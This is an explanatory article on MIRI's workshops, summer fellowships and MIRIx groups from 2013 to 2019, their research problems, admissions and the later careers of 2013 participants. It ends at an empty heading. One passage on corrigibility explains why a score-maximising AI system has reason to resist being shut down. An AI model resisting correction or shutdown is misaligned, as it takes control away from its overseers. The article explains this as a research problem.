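# MIRI's research workshops and summer fellowships as a route into academic careers, 2013–2019

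## What programs did MIRI run, and why?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Between 2013 and 2019 it brought mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers together to work on a small set of problems, mostly in logic and decision theory. Its staff thought these problems had to be solved before such a system could be safe. MIRI ran invitation-only research workshops, and from 2015 it also held a yearly summer fellows program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. It also paid the expenses of local study groups, which it called MIRIx groups.

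Many people who attended MIRI's workshops and fellowships now hold doctorates or university posts, but some already held them, and many others had begun a doctorate before MIRI invited them. Comparing attendance with later careers therefore proves little about what the events did. MIRI's aims are a better place to start.

### From outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recalled in January 2024 that the institute first aimed to hasten smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "Friendly AI" and researchers now call alignment, the problem of building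 a very capable system whose goals are good for people. From 2006 to 2012, though, it put most of its effort into outreach. It organised an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning grew into the web forum LessWrong.

MIRI turned to mathematics after an experiment in November 2012, when four researchers spent a week together and came away with the core result of a paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". The logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent formal language of any real strength cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four found that using probabilities avoids much of this problem. If P(φ) is the probability that a system gives to a sentence φ, the probabilities can be assigned consistently so that, whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system gives probability 1 to the statement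 that P(φ) lies between a and b. The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness.

After four people produced a theorem in a week, MIRI decided to repeat the exercise on a larger scale. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, describes this decision in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. In early 2013 the institute took its present name, judged that it had done enough outreach for the time being, and made technical research its main business. Muehlhauser set three goals for the workshops and the accompanying written descriptions of open problems: to find people MIRI should hire full time, to expose more researchers to the problems, and to make concrete progress on them. MIRI urgently needed to hire, since at the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff and Yudkowsky was the only researcher.

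Placing people in universities was not one of the goals. If anything, Muehlhauser saw MIRI as an alternative to a university. He complained that universities load some of their best researchers with teaching, grant-writing and service, and an independent institute could spare them that work. He did want academics to work on the problems. He had found earlier related work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described, and he concluded that a logician or an economist could treat many of them as ordinary questions in their own field, without mentioning AI. But he also thought that people working this way could spend all day on related questions without contributing to Friendly AI, and that those who kept Friendly AI in mind had contributed by far the most.

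His assessment at the end of the first year was mostly favourable. The workshops had turned up candidates to hire, and by his subjective estimate MIRI had published about as much research progress in 2013 as in all previous years combined. But exposing people to the problems had led to less independent work than he had hoped, and most participants went back to what they had been doing before.

They usually went back to a university. An academic research career begins with a doctorate, which takes three to six years of original research under a supervisor (longer in the United States than in Britain) and ends in a dissertation. Most people who want to stay then take a postdoctoral post, a fixed-term research job lasting one to three years, and often a second one after that. Far fewer reach a faculty post. In the United States this starts with an assistant professorship, and after about six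 years the university either grants tenure, which makes the job permanent, or ends the appointment. At every stage, committees look mainly at refereed publications and letters from established professors. MIRI had little of either to offer in 2013, when it published the results of its December workshop as seven of its own technical reports. Because these stages take years, someone who began a doctorate in 2013 could hardly have become an assistant professor before about 2019.

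### The problems on the table

MIRI named its research program "agent foundations" in a 2014 agenda, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". Agent foundations is mathematical work on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals reliably, including when it reasons about itself. Four problems from this program recur in the later work of people who attended MIRI's workshops and fellowships.

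**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out, even though they follow from what one knows. For example, before running any test, a person can sensibly put the chance that a random 300-digit number is prime at well under one percent. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this judgement, because it requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to whatever follows from the axioms and 0 to whatever contradicts them. It is hard to relax these rules without losing everything useful about them, and the main result of the July 2013 workshop was that one natural approach can fail. A method that learns from examples and comes to believe every true statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property" can end up giving probability zero to true statements that are one step more complex, of the form "for every number there is another that stands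 in this checkable relation to it".

MIRI's work on **decision theory** concerned how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. In the standard example, Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes cannot change what is already in them, yet people who take both end up with less money than those who take only the closed one. People rarely face such a predictor, but a computer program could often face one, because another program may be able to read its code.

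The problem of **self-trusting reasoners** is how a system can justify relying on a successor, or a later version of itself, that reasons as well as it does. Let T be the system's axioms, and write □P for "T proves P". Before the system hands over to a successor that also uses T, it needs to prove □P → P for the statements on which the successor will act. For example, it needs to prove that if the successor proves a step is safe, then the step is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if T already proves P. The system can therefore vouch only for those conclusions of its successor that it could have proved itself. It could avoid this by giving the successor weaker axioms, but then the axioms would get weaker with every generation. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle, and wrote about it under the headings of "tiling agents" and "Vingean reflection".

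An AI system is **corrigible** if it does not resist being corrected or shut down. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because a system that maximises almost any score will score less once it is off, and so has a reason to stay on. Rewarding it for shutting down may only give it a reason to cause its own shutdown.

In 2018, MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski recast the agenda around a single problem they called embedded agency. Textbook models separate the agent from its environment and connect the two through a clearly defined channel. MIRI explained in an update that November that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and has parts that may work against one another. People who attended MIRI's programs before 2018 tend to describe their work by the older names.

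### Workshops, summer programs and local groups

The research workshops ran from April 2013 to July 2018. The first lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, only five of whom could stay throughout. MIRI used it to try as many problems as possible and to learn which were tractable and which people were likely to contribute. Four one-week workshops followed that year, one in Oxford and the rest in Berkeley, with 8 to 13 participants each. MIRI's archive page *Research Workshops* lists 25 events and shows that they became much shorter after 2014.

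| Year | Research workshops | Summer fellows program |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 (one of three weeks, four of one week) | none |
| 2014 | 1 (nine days) | none |
| 2015 | 6 (three days each) | July, three weeks |
| 2016 | 9 (one to three days each) | June 19 to July 3 |
| 2017 | 3 (two days each) | 20 places |
| 2018 | 1 (three days) | June 27 to July 14 |
| 2019 | none | August 9 to 24 |

The workshops' purpose changed along with their length. The only workshop in 2014 was for people who had attended earlier ones. The six in 2015 were introductions for newcomers, with three on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on self-trusting reasoners. Four of the nine in 2016 belonged to a colloquium series that MIRI ran with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. These were larger, with 14 to 20 participants, and the series' speakers included established professors such as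 Stuart Russell of Berkeley. From August 2016, MIRI also held four workshops on safety problems that researchers could model in the machine learning systems of the time. The last workshop, in July 2018, was a weekend for research interns from MIRI and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley.

Errors in this archive's lists of names make it less reliable for tracing careers. The April 2013 entry lists eight people, where Muehlhauser counted 12, and the names are those of the July workshop. The entries for April and November 2017 list the same ten people, although the two events had different subjects, so at least one of those lists is probably wrong.

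The summer fellows program was a course as well as a research retreat. CFAR and MIRI organized the first one at short notice for July 2015, on condition that they could find at least 14 good participants. MIRI had a research team of three at the time. Nate Soares, who had just become executive director, wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that the summer program and that year's workshops were meant to "loosen our talent bottleneck" and to find more people who could do research in MIRI's style. According to MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), the first program had led to several hires, and the second would be smaller and more focused, combining training in problem-solving with a crash course on MIRI's current research. The program was free for participants.

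By 2018 the organisers had renamed the summer fellowship the AI Summer Fellows Program. Their announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, listed CFAR's reasoning curriculum, practice in forecasting AI, and crash courses in self-reference, logical uncertainty and decision theory. In its *2018 in Review* (2019), MIRI reported that the 2018 program was more mathematical than the previous one and better at starting lasting collaborations. The fifth and last program took place in August 2019 at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco.

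MIRIx groups, which began in 2014, required much less of everyone involved. A mathematician, computer scientist or philosopher anywhere in the world could apply to MIRI, gather some friends to read its papers, and have MIRI pay for snacks and dinner. More ambitious groups could hold a research workshop of several days, and MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting or had one join by video. The last list has 15 groups, from Vancouver to Kagoshima. MIRI gave similar reasons for funding the groups and the workshops. It wanted more people to think about AI safety, and it wanted to find researchers to invite to its main workshops or hire. Someone in a local group could go on to a workshop and then to a job in Berkeley. Those who ended up in a university instead did so by their own choice, since the program wasn't designed to lead there.

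### How the programs ended

The research workshops stopped first, probably because MIRI's needs had changed. In 2017 it began new research that needed engineers more than logicians, and it kept most of the results private. In 2018 it put much of its recruiting effort into eight workshops for programmers. The fellows program seems to have ended less deliberately. MIRI's fundraising appeal for 2020 still had a section headed "Workshops and scaling up". Then its staff left Berkeley in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and by December its leaders had concluded that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). That update does not mention the fellows program, so linking the program's end to these events is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

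MIRI had closed the MIRIx program by 2024. It now works mainly to persuade policymakers and the public that governments should halt the development of the most advanced AI (MIRI, *Announcing*, June 2026 newsletter). Its technical staff mostly study how such a halt could work. As of December 2025, MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025).

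## How were participants chosen, and what did they do?

Anyone could apply to a MIRI workshop, but MIRI chose whom to invite. It put an application form online in June 2013 and had received 227 applications by the end of December, not counting spam and applications from people who clearly could not do mathematical research.

MIRI had not yet reached a decision on 47 of the 227 applicants. It judged 60 of the other 180 promising, or one in three, and 23 of those 60 attended a workshop before the year ended. That is about 10% of all applicants, or 13% of those MIRI had decided on. The acceptance rate may have been higher, because some of the other 37 promising applicants may have declined an invitation or been waiting for a later workshop.

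The 23 were probably all the newcomers at the later workshops. MIRI's announcement of the April workshop named 12 people, four of whom had taken part in the November 2012 experiment. MIRI's archive lists the same 12 for April, so that entry is sound. According to the archive, 23 more people came for the first time between July and December: three in July, eight in September, and six each in November and December. Together with the 12 from April, they make up the 35 participants Muehlhauser counted for the year. So it seems that after April even people MIRI already knew filled in the form. The open call brought in roughly a dozen people with whom MIRI had had little or no contact, about half of the 23 and a third of everyone who took part that year.

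Returning participants took 20 of the 43 seats at the four workshops after April.

MIRI also published a list of recommended courses for people who wanted to prepare. Nate Soares, who was then at Google and later ran MIRI, was able to attend the December workshop only because he had worked through several of the textbooks on the list. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little, and Muehlhauser still wanted more experienced researchers, who would know the related results and how to write for peer review.

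### Admission to the summer program

MIRI's summer fellows program received 50 applications for 20 places in 2017, enough for 40% of applicants. In 2018, more than 170 people applied for 30 places, enough for fewer than 18%. The organisers had originally planned for 20 to 24 participants that year, according to *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*.

The program's dates also affected who attended. One reader of the 2018 announcement was interested in going but pointed out that the program clashed with three of the main AI conferences. The organisers replied that academic schedules and staff availability had left them no better dates, and promised to look at the conference calendar the next year. The clash gave people presenting papers that summer, who were already some way into academic careers in machine learning, a reason not to attend.

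Applicants in 2018 filled in a short form, and MIRI staff interviewed the finalists. In MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application*, the next year's form, applicants described their technical background, their research interests and "a time you were wrong". They also had to summarise a technical claim they disagreed with, such as one by Stuart Russell or Yudkowsky, and explain embedded agency as if to a bright middle schooler.

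There were also two puzzles about probability. In the easier one, a large bag holds two identical small bags. One small bag contains two red marbles, and the other contains one red and three blue. You pick a small bag at random and draw a marble from it, and it is red. What is the chance that a second marble from the same bag will also be red? The first draw is always red from the all-red bag and red a quarter of the time from the mixed bag, so the odds are four to one that you are holding the all-red bag. The second marble will be red only if you are, because the mixed bag would have only blue marbles left, so the answer is 4/5.

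The other puzzle was more philosophical. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people like you toss a coin and see heads, and the same is true of tails and of the coin landing on its edge. The puzzle was whether each outcome therefore has a probability of one third. It doesn't, because having infinitely many cases of each kind doesn't determine how common each kind is. Spotting the error takes some care about what a probability is, but no specialist training.

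After the application form, MIRI could interview applicants once or twice. It did not ask for transcripts or letters of recommendation on the form, and most of the questions were optional. Doctoral admissions committees rely heavily on both, so MIRI could consider people they would probably have passed over, such as self-taught programmers. But it also screened for clear reasoning and technical skill, and people with these strengths are more likely to do well in a university whether or not they attend a summer program.

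### A week at a 2013 workshop

Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems the group would work on. That year 42 people heard tutorials, including seven who came only for the first day of a workshop, among them the logician Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver. Muehlhauser estimated that about 35 of the 42 had not known the problems well before.

The participants spent the rest of the week working together on a few open questions. In September, for example, 11 people worked on decision theory. They brainstormed well-posed problems, built on a result from the April workshop about cooperation between computer programs, and invented new test cases, including one they called the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. They also made some progress on formalising "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned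 anything about its situation.

The April workshop was more loosely organized. MIRI planned the first nine days for all 12 participants and the remaining 13 days for only the four who had worked together in 2012, so most of the newcomers stayed for little more than a week. In July, eight people concentrated on logical uncertainty and the Löbian obstacle, and Muehlhauser judged that they made less progress per day than the larger April group.

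Writing up the results was a problem throughout the year. Mathematicians are slow to write up their work, especially once they have gone home to other jobs. In December, participants tried setting aside time during the workshop and in the days right after it to write "in quick and somewhat dirty form", while the results still felt fresh, as Benya Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013). This produced seven short reports on learning from evidence in mathematics and on self-trusting reasoners. Five of the 13 participants wrote the seven reports between them, and Fallenstein alone wrote three.

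Readers on LessWrong soon disputed the main example in one report, and its author, who had written it in a rush, apologised for anything "fishy" in it. But quick publication also let outsiders read and criticise the work within days, whereas earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. MIRI continued the practice, and after its introductory workshops in 2015, participants wrote online posts about the projects they had begun there.

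The participants seem to have enjoyed themselves. MIRI asked first-time attendees how happy they were to have come, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median answer was 8.5. But these people had chosen to spend a week on these problems, and the score measures how they felt about the trip, not whether they returned to the subject afterward.

### From summer course to retreat

The organisers of the hastily arranged 2015 program knew many good candidates would already have summer plans and considered waiting a year. They looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They expected participants with very different backgrounds to teach one another, and to split into separate groups when that worked better. MIRI later hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the program.

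By the second year the organisers had settled on a more definite plan. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, the program lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, who ranged from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. It had four phases:

1. Four days of CFAR's reasoning course, followed by a day of rest.
2. Two days of classes on MIRI's research agenda.
3. Three days of joint research, run much like a research workshop, and another day off.
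4. Three days of mixed activities. Participants practised forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who trains people to put numerical probabilities on events and check them later. They talked one-to-one with MIRI's researchers, and discussed "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways in which a system could fail. They also planned future research and collaborations.

The joint research took up less than a fifth of the program, and less time than CFAR's course, but MIRI had advertised the program partly as a retreat where its staff could work on open problems with potential collaborators. The program was probably more useful to an assistant professor as a retreat than as a course.

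The 2018 program lasted 18 days and included researchers from outside MIRI. CHAI, a university group in the same field, reported that one of its researchers, Daniel Filan, discussed alignment problems with the fellows and MIRI's staff and gave a short overview of its work (CHAI, 2018).

Six people also took part in a ten-week MIRI research internship that summer, from June through August, which included the fellows program. They then pursued separate lines of research, mostly on tiling agents. Some looked for ways an agent that maximises expected utility could come to trust a more capable successor. Others condensed early work on "subsystem alignment", the problem of stopping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. A third project built on Abram Demski's use of complete class theorems as a basis for decision theory. Roughly, these theorems show that a decision rule behaves as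 if it were maximising expected value under some set of probabilities, provided no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some.

MIRI (2019) described the fifth and last program as "an extended retreat for mathematicians and programmers". Applications closed on March 31, more than four months before the program began, avoiding the haste of 2015. The content was much the same as in 2016, and participants would also study the main disagreements among leaders in the field. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* emphasizes "deconfusion", MIRI's word for finding and fixing the places where one's understanding of a subject is incoherent.

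CFAR housed and fed participants for free at its venue in Bodega Bay. In return, it expected them to stay on site for all 16 days, with no appointments in other cities and no big academic deadline just after the program. In August, this was easier for undergraduates and doctoral students than for most people with jobs.

### A day for writing

In 2018 and 2019 the program included a writing day. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collected the results of the first one, held on July 10, 2018. Pace, who worked on the LessWrong site, wrote that all attendees had the entire day to write up ideas they had been thinking about and post them to the AI Alignment Forum, a new site for technical discussion. The forum's developers announced its test version that same day, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.

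That day, 28 posts went up from 24 accounts. Two accounts belonged to MIRI's researchers Garrabrant and Demski and one to Filan, the visitor from CHAI. So if all 30 places went to fellows who turned up, at least nine fellows published nothing under their own account. Others published more than once. Readers could respond the same day, whereas authors on most research projects wait months for feedback. One fellow posted an argument about conceptual problems with utility functions and, later that day, a second attempt at explaining it, presumably because readers had struggled with the first.

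The second writing day was August 22, 2019. In the opening post, *Announcement* (2019), Pace said the aim was to practise the skills needed for "forum participation as a research strategy". Most participants were not used to writing for the internet, and Pace wanted them to go through the whole process of writing, publishing and getting feedback, some of it in person.

Some regular readers doubted that the feedback would be any good. LessWrong normally had five or six new posts a day, and nearly 30 had arrived at once the year before. One reader kept switching between posts instead of thinking one through, and had to force out comments that would normally have come easily. Readers suggested warning the fellows to expect less attention than usual, so that a lack of replies did not discourage them from writing again. They also proposed spreading the posts over several days. Pace answered that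 too little of the program was left for that, and that delaying publication would spoil the exercise for people who were nervous about publishing.

Pace's remedy was to share the posts again, a few at a time. In *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1* (2019), Pace counted 34 posts written in less than 24 hours. Pace's later list, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (2019), has 32 apart from the opening announcement, and staff and organisers wrote at least five of those. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called the program "very successful" and highlighted posts by Adele Lopez, Daniel Kokotajlo, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. This was the organiser's own assessment, made a few weeks after the event, but anyone could read the posts and judge them.

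### How far this resembled a doctorate

A summer fellow did roughly what a doctoral student does in the first years of an American program. Fellows took courses, then worked on open problems alongside more experienced researchers and wrote up their results for others to criticise. MIRI's programs were much shorter than a doctorate, though. A doctoral supervisor reads a student's drafts for years and can steer the student away from a failing project. In 2013, 21 of the 35 workshop participants attended just one event, and even the ten-week internship was shorter than a university semester.

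A few people attended repeatedly and so had something closer to an apprenticeship, though they already knew the problems well and were more often teaching them to others. Fallenstein attended four of the five workshops in 2013, and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, attended three.

Online commenters did some of the work of peer review, sometimes well. After the July 2013 workshop, a reader of *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* asked whether the main theorem, proved by the mathematician Will Sawin, was just a special case of one that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir had published in 1982. Alex Mennen, who became a MIRI intern five years later, had looked at the older paper and thought it probably wasn't. Another reader then pointed out that Sawin's theorem is about probabilities that a computer can approximate, whereas Gaifman and Snir considered only probabilities that assign 1 to every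 true statement of basic arithmetic and 0 to every false one. By Tarski's theorem, nobody can define such probabilities within arithmetic, let alone compute them.

The feedback a forum post gets depends on who happens to be reading. When a reader of the 2019 roundup asked whether a fellow's way of picturing proofs as paths through a graph was standard in logic, the only answer was that it was non-standard "as far as I know". A good referee would have raised the same question, but a journal editor finds referees who know the subject, and authors have to satisfy them before the paper appears.

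Fellows did not leave with a qualification. MIRI and CFAR offered training, meals and lodging, and their announcements do not mention a certificate or academic credit. On the 2019 application form, MIRI asked whether it could share applicants' names with the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety work, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which sometimes had jobs to fill. That could help someone find work in AI safety, but a fellow who wanted to become a professor still had to get into a doctoral program, which required transcripts and recommendation letters that MIRI had not asked for.

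## Where did the 35 participants of the 2013 workshops go?

At least seven of the 35 participants in MIRI's 2013 workshops afterwards earned a doctorate, and at least four got their first faculty post. Two of those four now work on topics related to the workshops. The true numbers are probably higher, because the later careers of most other participants are unknown.

The 2013 participants are the best group to start with. MIRI published both their names and a total for that year, so anyone can check the list against the total. Thirteen years is also long enough for someone who was a student then to have reached a permanent university post.

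### Getting the names right

MIRI's website has two copies of its workshop archive. One has July's names under April 2013 by mistake, and the other has the correct 12 people.

The five lists contain exactly 35 different names with the correct copy, but only 33 with the faulty one. The two missing names are Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor, who attended only the April workshop that year. Steinhardt is now a professor at Berkeley, so anyone who used the faulty copy would miss one of the four new faculty members.

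The correct copy also has the real list for April 2017, with 17 people. It includes an August 2016 workshop that the faulty copy leaves out, so MIRI held ten workshops in 2016, not nine.

The affiliations on these lists are less reliable than the names. For the April 2013 workshop, MIRI's announcement lists Benya Fallenstein at the University of Vienna, while the archive lists her at Bristol. An affiliation also doesn't show rank, so someone listed under "Harvard" could be a first-year doctoral student or a professor.

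### Where they started

By the end of 2013, 15 of the 35 participants already had a doctorate, according to MIRI's review of that year. Nine doctorates were in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three participants held a faculty post at the rank of assistant professor or above. So at most 20 could still earn a first doctorate, and at most 32 could still take a first faculty post.

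MIRI did not name the three faculty members, and four participants could fit the description: John Baez of UC Riverside, Kenny Easwaran of the University of Southern California (USC), Gregory Wheeler of LMU Munich and Ilya Shpitser of Southampton. Shpitser was a lecturer, the usual British title for a first permanent post, and Muehlhauser may not have counted that as equal to an assistant professorship. He may just as easily have left out Wheeler, who belonged to a research center. The tally below counts all four as already having academic posts, which leaves 31 participants who could enter one, rather than 32.

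Andrew Critch finished his doctorate at Berkeley in May 2013, between the April and July workshops. MIRI's figure is for the end of the year, so it presumably includes him, and his doctorate does not count as new here.

University pages, CVs, thesis records and profiles by other organizations give a fairly full career history for 11 of the 35.

| Person | Position in 2013 | Doctorate | Latest known position |
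|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student, Stanford | Stanford, computer science, year unknown | Associate professor, UC Berkeley; chief executive, Transluce |
| Will Sawin | Doctoral student, Princeton | Princeton, 2016 | Professor, Princeton |
| Jeremy Hahn | Doctoral student, Harvard | Harvard, mathematics, 2018 | Associate professor with tenure, MIT |
| Catrin Campbell-Moore | Doctoral student, LMU Munich | LMU Munich, philosophy, 2016 | Senior lecturer, Bristol |
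| Jan Leike | Freiburg, role unknown | Australian National University, 2016 | Co-lead of alignment science, Anthropic |
| Ramana Kumar | Doctoral student, Cambridge | Cambridge, submitted 2015 | Safety researcher, DeepMind (in 2019) |
| Jacob Hilton | Oxford, role unknown | Leeds, set theory, 2016 | Executive director, Alignment Research Center |
| Andrew Critch | New PhD, UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley, mathematics, 2013 | Chief executive, Encultured AI; part-time researcher, CHAI |
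| Kenny Easwaran | Assistant professor, USC | UC Berkeley, logic, 2008 | Associate professor, UC Irvine |
| Ilya Shpitser | Lecturer, Southampton | UCLA, 2008 | Associate professor, Johns Hopkins |
| Gregory Wheeler | Philosophy faculty, LMU Munich | Rochester, philosophy and computer science, 2002 | Professor, Frankfurt School |

The proportions among these 11 probably don't hold for all 35 participants. Universities and large AI organizations publish profiles of their senior people, so successful careers are easier to trace than others.

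### The four new faculty members

All four were already doctoral students when they came to their first workshop.

Steinhardt came in April, having won a Hertz fellowship, an American award for doctoral students, the year before. He earned his doctorate in computer science under Percy Liang and also worked as a research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a speaker's biography from a conference in Singapore. He is now an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley and runs Transluce, a research organization he co-founded. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, his main goal is to make machine learning systems "reliable and aligned with human values", and his subjects include robustness and how to specify what a system should be rewarded for.

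That is close to MIRI's purpose but very different from its mathematics. Steinhardt also had doubts early on about how MIRI worked. Muehlhauser cited a recorded conversation with him as an example when he wrote that strong researchers often found MIRI's work too informal or unclear.

Campbell-Moore's work is much closer to the workshops' subjects. She attended the November workshop in Oxford, where topics included probabilistic logic and agents that reason about themselves. Her thesis, *Self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016), concerns sentences that mention their own probability, such as one stating that its probability is not greater than 1/2. This sentence becomes false if a person is confident in it and true otherwise. The result that led MIRI to start its workshops dealt with closely related puzzles about systems that describe their own probabilities.

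Campbell-Moore didn't need MIRI to find this subject, though. The Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's *Dr. Catrin Campbell-Moore* lists Hannes Leitgeb as her doctoral supervisor, and he was one of the first-day visitors in 2013. Wheeler, who came to the November workshop too, was also at LMU Munich. So MIRI had invited several people from a university where philosophers were already working on such questions. After her doctorate, Campbell-Moore spent a year as a research fellow at Cambridge and then moved to Bristol. She still works on the subject, and the University of Bristol's *Dr Catrin Campbell-Moore* lists her as leader of a project on "undermining beliefs" and imprecise probabilities.

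The other two went back to pure mathematics. This is more surprising for Sawin, who settled a question about logical uncertainty by proving the main theorem of the week-long July workshop in Berkeley, and who returned in December. He completed his doctorate in 2016 under the number theorist Nicholas Katz. He then worked at ETH Zurich and at Columbia, where he held a research fellowship, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Will Sawin*. He is now a professor at Princeton. On his home page, *Will Sawin*, he describes research on number theory and combinatorics, much of it using étale cohomology, a set of tools from algebraic geometry. He mentions neither logic nor AI.

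Hahn came only once, in December 2013, during the first year of his doctorate at Harvard. He is an algebraic topologist, someone who uses algebra to classify shapes and spaces. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists 23 papers and appendices, all in topology or neighbouring parts of mathematics. His career shows how long the academic route takes. He finished his doctorate in May 2018, spent three years at MIT as a postdoctoral instructor, became an assistant professor there in July 2021 and received tenure in July 2025. In a 2019 survey, when MIRI's programs ended, he would have appeared as a postdoc.

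Of the four new faculty members, one works on a subject the workshops covered, another is concerned with AI safety, and the other two do work with no visible connection to MIRI.

### The academics who stayed

Easwaran, Shpitser and Wheeler already had doctorates and university posts when MIRI invited them. All three have since changed universities and stayed in academia.

Easwaran came to the September workshop on decision theory. He had been an assistant professor at USC since 2009 and became an associate professor at Texas A&M in August 2014, 11 months after the workshop. One week in Berkeley can hardly have affected that appointment much, since universities judge candidates for such posts on years of publications. He became a full professor in 2021 and moved to UC Irvine in 2023 as an associate professor. UC Irvine's *New faculty interview* (2023) describes his subject as how people, animals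 and AI systems achieve their goals in an uncertain world. This is very close to MIRI's interests, but Easwaran already specialised in logic and probability before MIRI held its first workshop, and that expertise is probably why MIRI wanted him there.

Shpitser attended the same workshop. He had earned his doctorate at UCLA in 2008 under Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, and had then been a research fellow at Harvard, according to an old speaker's profile, *Ilya Shpitser*. By 2017 he was an assistant professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins. That year he won an American Statistical Association prize for teaching causal inference (Amstat News, *2017 Causality in Statistics Award Winner Announced*).

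Shpitser's current rank is less certain than the other entries in the table. It comes from ScholarLink's *Dr. Ilya Shpitser*, a third-party profile that lists him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins but also lists his old job in Southampton as current. He still seems to be at Johns Hopkins, because Jacob Chen, a doctoral student there who finished his first degree in December 2023, names Shpitser as his adviser on his home page, *Jacob M. Chen*.

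Wheeler came in November and December. He holds a joint doctorate in philosophy and computer science, so he must be the one person with that combination in MIRI's count. He left Munich in February 2017 to become a professor of both subjects in Frankfurt (Daily Nous, *Wheeler from LMU to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management*, 2017). He had recently been researching machine learning. According to the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *Gregory Wheeler*, he now teaches machine learning and generative AI to master's students.

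### Those who left for companies and nonprofits

Three more participants finished doctorates after 2013 and then went to work on AI safety outside universities.

Leike is the best known of them. MIRI listed him at the University of Freiburg in November 2013 and at the Australian National University by June 2015. He completed a doctorate there in 2016 on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He then worked at DeepMind, co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and later became a co-leader of Anthropic's alignment science team, according to *Jan Leike*, an undated profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He is the participant most likely to have started a doctorate after attending a workshop. At least five of the other six who later earned doctorates had already begun them.

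Hilton may well have been at Leeds already when he came to the workshop. MIRI listed him at Oxford in November 2013 and at Leeds in May 2015, but he finished his doctorate there in 2016, and a British doctorate usually takes three or four years. His dissertation, in mathematical logic, was titled "Combinatorics of countable ordinal topologies" (Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jacob Haim Hilton*). He went from Leeds to OpenAI, where he worked on training models from human feedback, and now directs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on understanding the internal workings of neural networks (MATS's *Jacob Hilton*). Leike, Hilton and Paul Christiano, another 2013 participant, all co-wrote OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions.

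Kumar was in the middle of a doctorate at Cambridge when he came to the November workshop, and he submitted his thesis in May 2015. *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) presents a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, together with a proof that the translation is correct. This is an established branch of computer science, and he could have written the thesis without knowing about MIRI. But he also won a grant for a side project much closer to the workshop's subject. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, recommended $36,750 for him to apply formal verification to an agent that has to trust a modified version of itself (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, 2016). By March 2019 he was a safety researcher at DeepMind, according to Creighton's interview with him for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning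 in Self-Improving AI* (2019). His position since then is unknown.

Critch had the most obvious chance of an ordinary academic career and gave it up the soonest. In September 2013, a few months after finishing his doctorate, he took leave from a postdoc in Ohio to help build CFAR. He had co-founded CFAR while still a student, before he attended any MIRI workshop, so the workshops were at most part of the reason. He then traded stocks for a year or so, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and spent about four years as a full-time research scientist at CHAI, which is a university job but not a faculty post. He now runs Encultured AI, a company he co-founded that trades as HealthcareAgents, and in 2022 he still worked at CHAI about one day a week.

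Leike, Hilton, Kumar and Critch all came back for at least one MIRI workshop between 2015 and 2017, while none of the seven people who hold university posts appears on any list after 2013. The difference is striking for such a small group, although the lists are incomplete because MIRI's archive gives only institutions for the four colloquium workshops of 2016. It doesn't show that the extra workshops led anyone away from a university, since people who already cared most about AI safety would have been more likely both to return and to take a job in it.

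### The other 24

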